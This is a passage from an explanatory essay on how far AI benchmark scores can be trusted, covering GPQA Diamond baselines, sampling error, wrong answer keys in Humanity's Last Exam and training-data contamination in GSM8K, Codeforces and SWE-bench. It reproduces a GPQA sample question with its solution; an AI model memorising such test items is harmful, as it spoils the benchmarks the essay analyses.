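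*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts faulty test questions into three groups: ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, and grading faults. Its method looks for questions on which models' results don't fit their results on the rest of the test. An expert guided by this method found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed.

### How GPQA was made

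David Rein and colleagues designed the questions in GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to be too hard for a clever person with a search engine. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Rein and colleagues reported that other experts in the same field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders with free use of the web scored 34%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, still quotes these figures on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page.

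The outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%, after the usual correction for blind guessing. The gap shows that the questions test specialist knowledge. The experts' uncorrected score of 65% is harder to interpret, because when an expert disagrees with the answer key, either the expert or the key may be wrong.

A sample question in *GPQA*, the guide to a version of the test on a British government software site, asks about two energy levels in a quantum system. One level lasts 10^-9 seconds and the other 10^-8. Which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart? A short lifetime blurs a level's energy by roughly

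ħ / lifetime,

where ħ is a physical constant, about 6.6 × 10^-16 electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived level therefore has a blur of about 7 × 10^-7 electronvolts (eV). The options are 10^-4, 10^-8, 10^-9 and 10^-11 eV, and only 10^-4 exceeds the blur. Typing the question into a search engine in 2023 would have turned up the formula at best, and the reader would still have had to recognise that it applied.

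### Diamond and the human baseline

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the 448 questions. Both expert checkers answered these questions correctly, and most outsiders got them wrong. Requiring both experts to be correct removes many bad questions, since two experts working independently are unlikely to both match an incorrect answer key.

Choosing questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong also raises the experts' average score and lowers the outsiders'. The figures of 65% and 34% therefore don't apply to Diamond, though people often quote them for it. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives them for the 198 Diamond questions.

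New experts, who played no part in the selection, give a fairer baseline, but even they should find Diamond easier than the full set. Suppose that experts have a 90% chance on half of all questions and a 40% chance on the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts will both succeed on 81% of the easier half and on 16% of the harder half. The easier questions then make up 81/97, or 84%, of the selection, and new experts would average about 82% on it. More generally, if p is an expert's chance of success on a question, the expected score of a new expert is

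average of p³ / average of p².

In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to take Diamond. They scored just under 70%, well below 82%, according to a Nature news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The figure usually given is 69.7%. Perhaps experts' chances vary less between questions than in this example, and much of the agreement between the original checkers was luck. Or perhaps OpenAI's recruits were working further from their own specialities, since a PhD in chemistry covers only a small part of the field. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts or the time they had, so the comparison behind the claim that a model has beaten "PhD-level" humans is thinly documented.

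### From 39% to 88% in 13 months

The table corrects each score for blind guessing, as in the case of the bar exam.

| Test taker | Score published | Question set | Score | Share of answers known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | Whole benchmark | 39% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Diamond | 50.4% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | Diamond | 50.6% | 34% |
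| o1-preview | September 2024 | Diamond | 73.3% | 64% |
| o1 | September 2024 | Diamond | 77.3% | 70% |
| o3 | December 2024 | Diamond | 87.7% | 84% |
| OpenAI's experts | September 2024 | Diamond | 69.7% | 60% |

GPT-4's score comes from a different set of questions, so its comparison with the next score in the series is only approximate. The o3 score is the one OpenAI announced before release. OpenAI lists 83.3% without tools for the version it later sold.

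Most of the rise came with reasoning models. GPT-4o answered about a third of the Diamond questions correctly, while o1 answered more than two-thirds. Andrew White, a chemist at FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, told Nature that observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4, and that o1 changed this.

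The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Model | Biology (19 questions) | Chemistry (93) | Physics (86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 40.2% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 65.9% | 59.9% | 89.4% |
| o1 | 69.2% | 64.7% | 92.8% |

o1 got about 53 more questions right than GPT-4o, 29 of them in physics and 23 in chemistry. In chemistry it was still at 65%, below the experts' average for all three subjects together. Physics questions often come down to a calculation with several steps, and o1's training had made it much better at those, as its results in competition mathematics also show. "Exceeds PhD-level accuracy" was therefore a good description of o1 in physics and a doubtful one in chemistry.

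### How much luck is in a score

With only 198 questions, a different selection of equally hard questions could have produced a noticeably different score. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 6.4 points, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 76%. For the 19 biology questions, the margin is around 20 points, and each question is worth more than 5 points.

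o1's lead over OpenAI's experts was 7.6 points, or about 15 questions. If the two scores varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be 4.4 points, and a lead of 7.6 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The announced o3's lead of 18 points is far outside it.

Comparisons between two models can be more precise, because both answer the same questions and only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. Suppose o1 and o1-preview differed on 30 questions, with o1 right on 19 and o1-preview on 11. That would produce the four-point gap in their scores, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance even by this more precise method.

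The amount of reasoning can matter more than the choice of model. In December 2025 the testers behind the British guide ran three recent models once each. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.9% in 70 minutes. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, worse than o1-preview had done more than a year earlier. It finished all 198 questions in two minutes, which suggests that it did hardly any reasoning.

### Picking, explaining and discovering

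Someone who knew only that widely separated energy levels are easier to tell apart would also choose 10^-4 eV, because it is the largest of the four options. They would get the same mark as someone who can derive the uncertainty in each level's energy from its lifetime and explain where the formula comes from.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) adapted Diamond to test something closer to explanation. For each question they prepared a correct worked solution and a deceptive one that argues for a wrong option, with its first error marked. The models' task is to find the flaw. GPT-4 drafted both solutions. Experts then corrected the sound ones where necessary and rewrote most of the deceptive ones, with instructions to make the mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-specialist. The study uses this method on five sets of material, including medicine and programming, and human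 experts still did better than the best models of early 2025 on some of the tasks.

Marking explanations by machine is also difficult. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested programs designed to detect faulty reasoning in a model's answer. They replaced the final answer with the correct one, left the reasoning unchanged, and ran the programs again on four benchmarks, including Diamond. Several programs then performed very differently, which means they had relied more on the answer than on the reasoning.

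OpenAI was fairly careful when it announced o1, claiming only that the model was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Scientists also spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth asking, designing experiments and working out why they failed, all without a list of four options that is certain to include the right answer.

### Are the Diamond questions sound?

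While preparing their solutions, Recchia and colleagues had 20 expert validators, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, review all 198 questions. The researchers marked seven as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, an original checker had also expressed doubt. The validators had seen the official solution before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

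*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for bad questions without using experts. It uses a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability from all its answers and then checks whether stronger models favour the official answer or another option. The method flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models tended to choose the same "wrong" option. Either the answer key is wrong, or the question contains a trap that misleads only those with enough relevant knowledge. The paper treats the six as correctly keyed because a non-specialist can't tell which explanation is right.

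Both checks point to about 3.5% of the questions. That is low for such difficult material, but not much lower than the 4.6% the statistical method flagged across all the benchmarks in its sample.

Such a small share of doubtful questions made no difference when the best models scored 50%, but it matters in 2026. Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, and the highest-scoring model from another company is Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. If the answer key were wrong on the seven questions that Recchia and colleagues rejected, a model that answered everything correctly would score 96.5%. The sampling margin at this level is nearly three points, so the order of the leading models is not meaningful. Vals AI reports a top score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* results page and says it no longer runs the test on new models.

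Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated and treats it as typical of benchmarks that use text-only questions with easily graded answers that an expert can work out within hours. Two successors from early 2025 kept this format but were designed to be harder, one by covering more fields and the other by asking more obscure questions.

### SuperGPQA: more fields and more options

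*SuperGPQA* (2025), from a group that includes researchers at ByteDance, has 26,529 questions in 285 fields, including agriculture and light industry, which earlier tests mostly left out. Each question has nearly ten options on average, so the chance level is about 10%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was the best model at the time and scored 61.8%. With so many questions, the sampling margin on that figure is about 0.6 points, a tenth of the margin on a Diamond score of 70%. But a single field may have as few as 50 questions, which raises the margin for that field to 13 or 14 points.

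The project also had wrong answer keys. At first the team trusted questions and answers from exercise websites, and later spent a great deal of time and money correcting them. Leading models often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty working, presumably because they had learned from those pages. The team concluded that any question on which the models choose the same wrong option should be rechecked.

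This adds another explanation for the six suspicious Diamond questions. Strong models may agree on an answer because it is correct, because the question misled them in the same way, or because their training data contained the same mistake.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of questions meant to be at the limit of what any specialist knows. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature in January 2026, describes the exam. HLE has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the others offer at least five options. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in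 a hummingbird's tail supports.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors entered questions on a website, where several of the leading models of late 2024 tried to answer them. A question went forward only if every model failed, or all but one if it was multiple choice. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then narrowed these down. The organisers kept some of the accepted questions private to check whether models were doing better on the public ones only because they had seen them.

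| Model | HLE score | Used to filter the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Yes |
| o1 | 8.0% | Yes |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |

The filter makes the models in the upper half of the table look weaker than they are. GPT-4o scored 2.7% because the organisers had removed the questions it could answer, and it scored above zero because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. Part of the rise from 2.7% to 25.3% may therefore come from the filter, which used GPT-4o but not the higher-scoring model.

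The models were also badly overconfident. The organisers asked each one how sure it was of its answers and measured the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, which was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and still 50 for GPT-5. A user who asked GPT-4o one of these questions would usually have got a wrong answer with no warning.

According to the Nature paper, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

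### Disputed answers in HLE

A filter that keeps questions no model can answer also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers, or 27%.

The reviewers were poorly placed to fix this, because the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question. In 2025 FutureHouse, White's organisation, compared the text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. It found that 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points, directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature, according to a forum post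 that quotes its analysis, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

The organisers then ran their own check and put the rate at about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. They attribute most of the difference to the number of reviewers. If one dissenting expert were enough to reject a question, their figure would rise to 25%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that showed the question writer's answer was right. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole benchmark, even after two rounds of auditing and repair.

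In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions concern only the question writer's explanation, which does not affect scoring, so the small number of unchanged questions is less alarming than it looks. Among the questions that failed the first check, more had an invalid explanation than a valid one, while about half had a valid final answer.

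Some corrections are themselves open to argument. One question concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which a draft model proposes each token and a target model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to the token. If the same model plays both roles, how often does it accept? The author's answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly always, since the ratio is 1. In theory they are right, but an engineer who had run such a system might well prefer the original answer. HLE's organisers had deliberately invited questions that draw on hands-on experience of this sort.

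The corrections raised every model's score on the text-only questions:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Questions with a changed problem or answer: original | The same questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
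| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the questions the team changed in a way that affects scores, so those questions must make up about 26% (7.8/29.9) of the total. GPT-5.2's gains give the same result. This share is well above the organisers' 15.4% and close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

But 26% may be too high an estimate of the original errors. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left unchanged and 52.5% on the ones they corrected, and Grok scored about 24% and 43%. Corrected questions should not be so much easier than the rest. The team used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, and although experts made the final decisions, this may have shifted some answers towards those that models tend to produce. The unchanged group also includes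 most of the 689 uncertain questions, where further errors in the answer key may be lowering scores. The corrections did not change the ranking of the five models.

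## Contamination: when the test was in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise scores, whereas wrong answer keys mostly lower them. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The effect on a score depends on what test material the training data included and how much it helped the model.

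### What a model may have seen

People use the word for several different things.

| What the model has met | Example | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question with its answer | A web page that reprints a GSM8K problem and its solution | The model can recite the answer |
| A paraphrase | The same problem about different people, in other words | The model can recall the method, and a text search won't find the source |
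| A solution in the task itself | A GitHub issue in which a user has already posted the fix | The model only has to copy it, even if it never saw the task in training |
| Practice on similar tasks | Thousands of other school word problems | The model gets better at this type of question, perhaps without getting better at anything else |

Training a model on practice problems is legitimate, just as it is for bar candidates to study old questions, but it distorts comparisons. If one company trains its model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K and another doesn't, the gap between their scores partly reflects that difference in training. Comparisons across years have the same weakness, because developers have more reason to train for a benchmark once it is famous.

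The categories also overlap. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the original questions from the training data still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data (text that models generate to train other models). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question. One question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The team found a differently written function for the same job in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. A beginner's programming course might well contain one too, so it is hard to separate this kind of contamination from education.

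### How OpenAI checked GPT-4

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for test questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. It then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the original and new scores.

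Fifty characters without spaces make up about ten English words. If a copy differs from the original by one character in every 100, half of the possible strings still match, and the chance that at least one of three matches is 1 − (1/2)^3, or 88%. If it differs by one character in every 50, none match. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, called the method brittle because it would miss a problem whose names and numbers had been changed.

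Spiesberger and colleagues later tried the same search on the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. It caught 6.5% of those for Codeforces problems and 0.3% of those for MBPP. Adding other checks, some from developers and some standard baselines, raised this only to 10.9% and 0.6%. (Many of these duplicates share no wording with the test question, so a text search was never likely to find them.)

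The search can also produce false positives. It left out the answers, so a match shows only that the model may have seen the question. In an exam with reading passages, the matching string may come from a passage published elsewhere.

OpenAI published the results exam by exam. The table gives a selection, with multiple-choice sections only for the two AP exams.

| Test | Share of questions found in the training data | GPT-4's score on those | Score on the rest |
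|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | – | 74.5% |
| Medical self-assessment | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| HumanEval | 25% | about 71% | 65.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| LSAT | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| AP English Language | 53% | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| AP English Literature | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

The bar exam result has support beyond the 0% contamination figure. The essay questions date from July 2022, and GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021. AI Snake Oil, which is scathing about the other exams, says OpenAI's partners probably tested GPT-4 on a new bar exam. The model's training data no doubt included plenty of bar preparation material, but students study such material too.

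OpenAI doesn't list a score for the matching HumanEval problems. The 71% is calculated from the overall score of 67.0% and the 65.6% on the rest. The matching problems make up a quarter of HumanEval, or 41 problems, so the gap between 71% and 66% amounts to two or three problems and could easily be luck.

The strangest result is on the LSAT, where GPT-4 correctly answered 25 of the 39 questions it had apparently seen (64%) and 51 of the 61 others (84%). Seeing a question in advance surely doesn't make it harder. The gap is a little over two standard errors, but LSAT questions often come in groups that share a passage, so luck could produce a gap this size more easily than that suggests. The 39 questions may also have been harder to begin with, as Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out. If GPT-4 would have got half of them right without seeing them first, exposure would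 have added 14 percentage points, and the table would look the same. Comparing seen questions with unseen ones therefore can't measure the benefit of exposure, because the two groups differ in other ways.

Kaitchup also objects to the rescored exam. GPT-4's LSAT score rises from 163 to 169 without the questions that matched its training data, but no human has taken an LSAT with 39% of the questions missing, so there are no human scores to compare it with.

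OpenAI noted that the differences across its exams were generally small and went in both directions about equally often, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the results. That conclusion is reasonable for exact copies. Differences in difficulty should roughly cancel out over dozens of exams, so a large benefit from seen text would probably show. The medical self-assessment is the best single example, with almost no difference between the 200 matching questions and the 880 others. On the GRE writing test, both essay prompts were in the training data, but GPT-4 placed only around the 54th percentile. However, the search counts a paraphrased question as unseen. If the "clean" questions include many paraphrases, both groups are contaminated and comparing them shows little.

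### GSM1k: the same test with new questions

A better approach is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems and cost Scale AI about $180,000.

The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps, without any help from language models. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's. GSM-Symbolic, Apple's set of altered GSM8K questions, was made without this precaution.

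Two tests with people suggest that the new problems are a good match for those in GSM8K. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
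| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

The largest drop was 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems at almost every size, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences of a point or two are within the sampling error, and the leading models showed practically no drop. That includes GPT-4, even though OpenAI had deliberately included GSM8K's training problems in its data.

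Zhang and colleagues consider two reasons why the leading models held up. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at school mathematics to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. The team leans towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

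They also looked for signs of memorised text. A model that has seen a passage in training tends to assign it a higher probability, so the team calculated how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions, averaged per character:

(1/c) · Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}),

where the x's are the tokens of the text and c is its length in characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings.

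Some models were exceptions. The Llemma models assigned the GSM8K text a very high probability, and their developers had reported a few of its problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability but lost 7 points. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this revealed the correct steps but not the questions. Developers may also choose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score, which favours versions that happen to do well on those questions.

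### What a matched test can't detect

Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k shows whether it remembers particular questions, but not how much it has gained from practising that type of question, because such practice raises both scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how large this gain can be. They split MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems, in half and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the other, so a GSM1k-style comparison of the two halves would not have detected the contamination. The model's score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed at about 28%. The team calls this shallow generalisation because the model improved on the benchmark but not on the wider skill. But random guessing on TrueDetective scores about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show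 improvement.

Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised accuracy on the unseen half of MBPP from 46% to 54%, and on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic logic puzzles hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse.

The team then tested a lower level of contamination, with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR problems among 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR left out of training than the same models trained without the rewritten problems. The researchers describe this level as realistic, but they took the rate from MBPP, whose simple tasks are very common. They found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's training data that they searched.

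### Coding problems from before and after the cutoff

Contest problems have publication dates, so contamination can be tested by comparing a model's results on problems published before and after its training data ends. A model whose training data ends in September 2021 could have memorised a problem from August 2021 but is very unlikely to have memorised one from that October.

The programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems. It solved 10 out of 10 from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones, according to AI Snake Oil. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the 20 problems, the chance of all ten being old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000. Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could produce a link to the contest, although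 it had no internet access.

Contamination did not affect GPT-4's official Codeforces rating of 392, because OpenAI used recent contests. That may be one reason the rating was so low.

In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a larger study. They used Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles usually solved by programming. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the problem might have appeared in the training data. They then estimated how a model's success depended on this count and on the problem's difficulty, separately for problems published before and after the training cutoff.

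The models did better on Codeforces problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only for problems from before the training cutoff. This is better evidence of contamination than a fall in scores alone, because if popular problems were simply easier, the link should have appeared in both periods. It isn't conclusive, because newer problems had had less time to spread on GitHub and their counts may have varied too little to reveal a link. Neither model solved any of the 72 Project Euler problems from after the cutoff.

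LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark, made this kind of comparison routine. It keeps adding contest problems labeled with their publication dates, so a tester can score each model only on problems published after its training data ends.

### What models remember of SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public issues and their public fixes, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Some issues also give the solution away. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, in which 32.67% of successful patches had a solution already in the issue text or comments. A human programmer would have copied the fix too, so these successes are little evidence of either memorization or skill.

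Models also memorize the projects. Song cites Liang and colleagues (2025), in which models gave the correct file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. Because models can often guess where code is located in an unfamiliar project, the 23-point difference is better evidence of memorization than the 76%.

In Song's own experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, in separate sessions. On two tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites, it wrote the same patch all five times, in under six seconds and without any visible reasoning. The patches were almost identical to the original fixes, and they worked even though the model had not been shown the project's code. On another task, which earlier reports had listed as memorised, its patches differed each time and it reasoned at length. It is hard to see how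 a model could write a patch that fits code it was not shown without remembering that code, but two short fixes can't show how common such memorisation is.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) reported a larger recall experiment on SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific. They gave the model the task's ID and a few pieces, with no access to the code, and added more pieces each round. After each round, they checked the answer for details of the real solution that the prompt had not supplied. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows the project could sometimes work out from the issue.

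The team then disguised the projects to measure how much this familiarity helped. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout, reordered the code and rewrote the part around the fault, without changing what the programs did. For example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
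| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and rewording the issues caused almost none. The models also had to search much more. On one Django task, a model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. Gemini's drop is the largest partly because the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

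Good names also help programmers who have never seen a project, so a disguise might make any task harder. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, which suggests that the drop on SWE-bench came from lost familiarity. But a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide, and the team ran this control on only one model.

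By contrast, SWE Atlas, Scale AI's benchmark of other programming work, found evidence against copying. Its refactoring tasks also come from public projects whose solutions models could have seen. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the models' successful solutions with the published ones by dividing the number of added lines that appeared in both by the number of distinct lines that appeared in either. Copied solutions would score close to 1, but the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, the average was only about 0.1.

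The overlap ratio of 0.51 on refactoring means that two equally long solutions would share about two-thirds of their lines. But refactoring often moves existing code around, so independent programmers would also share many lines. The comparison would detect a model that recites a solution but miss one that remembers only where to look, and that kind of memory seems to provide most of the help on SWE-bench. Raghavendra and colleagues say that the result doesn't rule out contamination.

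### "The model saw it, so the score is void"

Critics often move straight from exposure to dismissal. For the score to be void, four things have to be true:

1. The test, or something close to it, was in the training data.
2. The model retained enough of it to help with the answers.
3. It therefore got questions right that it would otherwise have got wrong.
4. There were enough such questions to account for the score.

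There is no good evidence that GPT-4's training data contained the bar exam questions. It did contain the GRE essay prompts, but these include no answers to memorize. Some GSM8K problems were in Llemma's training data, but they seem to have hardly helped it. Contamination raised Phi-2's GSM8K score by about six points, but the model still solved half of the new problems, so the score was meaningful.

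GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 old Codeforces problems but none of the new ones, so its score on the old problems was no evidence that it could solve unfamiliar ones.

SWE-bench Verified lies between these extremes. Many of its tasks were in the training data, and the models have clearly memorised some of them, but they kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores when the projects were disguised. Those figures may overstate the models' ability, because a model might still match a task to its training data by its logic after the names have changed. OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on the benchmark makes sense for comparing leading models, which were only a few points apart, but it doesn't show that the rise from 2% in 2023 was illusory.

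Contamination is therefore a reason to discount a score, but by how much has to be measured in each case. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, up from GPT-3.5's 57%. Memorised questions can't explain that gain, because it is far larger than any model's drop on GSM1k, and GPT-4 had no drop. Practice on similar problems could explain part of it, given gains like the 20 points on MuSR. Finding no matches in the training data doesn't show that a score is clean, because text searches miss nearly all paraphrases.

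### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep tests out of the training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, has a marker string in every file so that developers can filter the files out. OpenAI still found that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and left the benchmark out of its results. Filtering can fail even for exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test questions word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets, although the developers had run their own check. The developers have since fixed the mistake, which outsiders could find only because Olmo's training data is public, unlike that of the leading commercial models.

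Private test sets are kept off the web. GPT-4's 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, comes from a secret set of questions, and it scored almost the same, 95.6%, on the public ones. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues trusted companies not to train on GSM1k, but kept a few extra problems back in case they did. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, a serious drawback given the error rates in Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues therefore promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%.

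Fresh questions can be public because the models have not had time to learn them. But they are expensive and can leak as soon as they are published, as Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They are also in short supply. On a test of 110 tasks, a score of 17% has a standard error of 3.6 points, so only large differences between models would show. A new question can also be a paraphrase of an old one.

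Developers can instead screen their results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it checked three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the suspicious tasks out of its main scores, according to Raghavendra and colleagues. As with removing 39% of the LSAT questions, the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest also reporting a second benchmark from the same field. If only the first score rises, the model has probably been trained for that test. The model must score well above chance on the second benchmark, a condition their own TrueDetective comparison didn't meet.

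One remedy keeps the old test and tries to suppress memorised answers as the model responds. When a model has memorised a question, its repeated answers tend to converge on a single wording. Hou and colleagues detect when the model is falling back on that wording and lower the probability of its next token to that of the second most likely token, which pushes the model towards other answers.

Hou and colleagues also compare the models question by question, and find that earlier methods of this kind restored much less than researchers had thought from comparing only average scores. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time. A treated model that always solves one and never the other has the same 50% average, but it doesn't match the clean model on either question. The question-by-question comparison requires a clean copy of the same model. Researchers can make one in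 an experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI could make one for GPT-4.

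## Test format: how the way of asking changes the score

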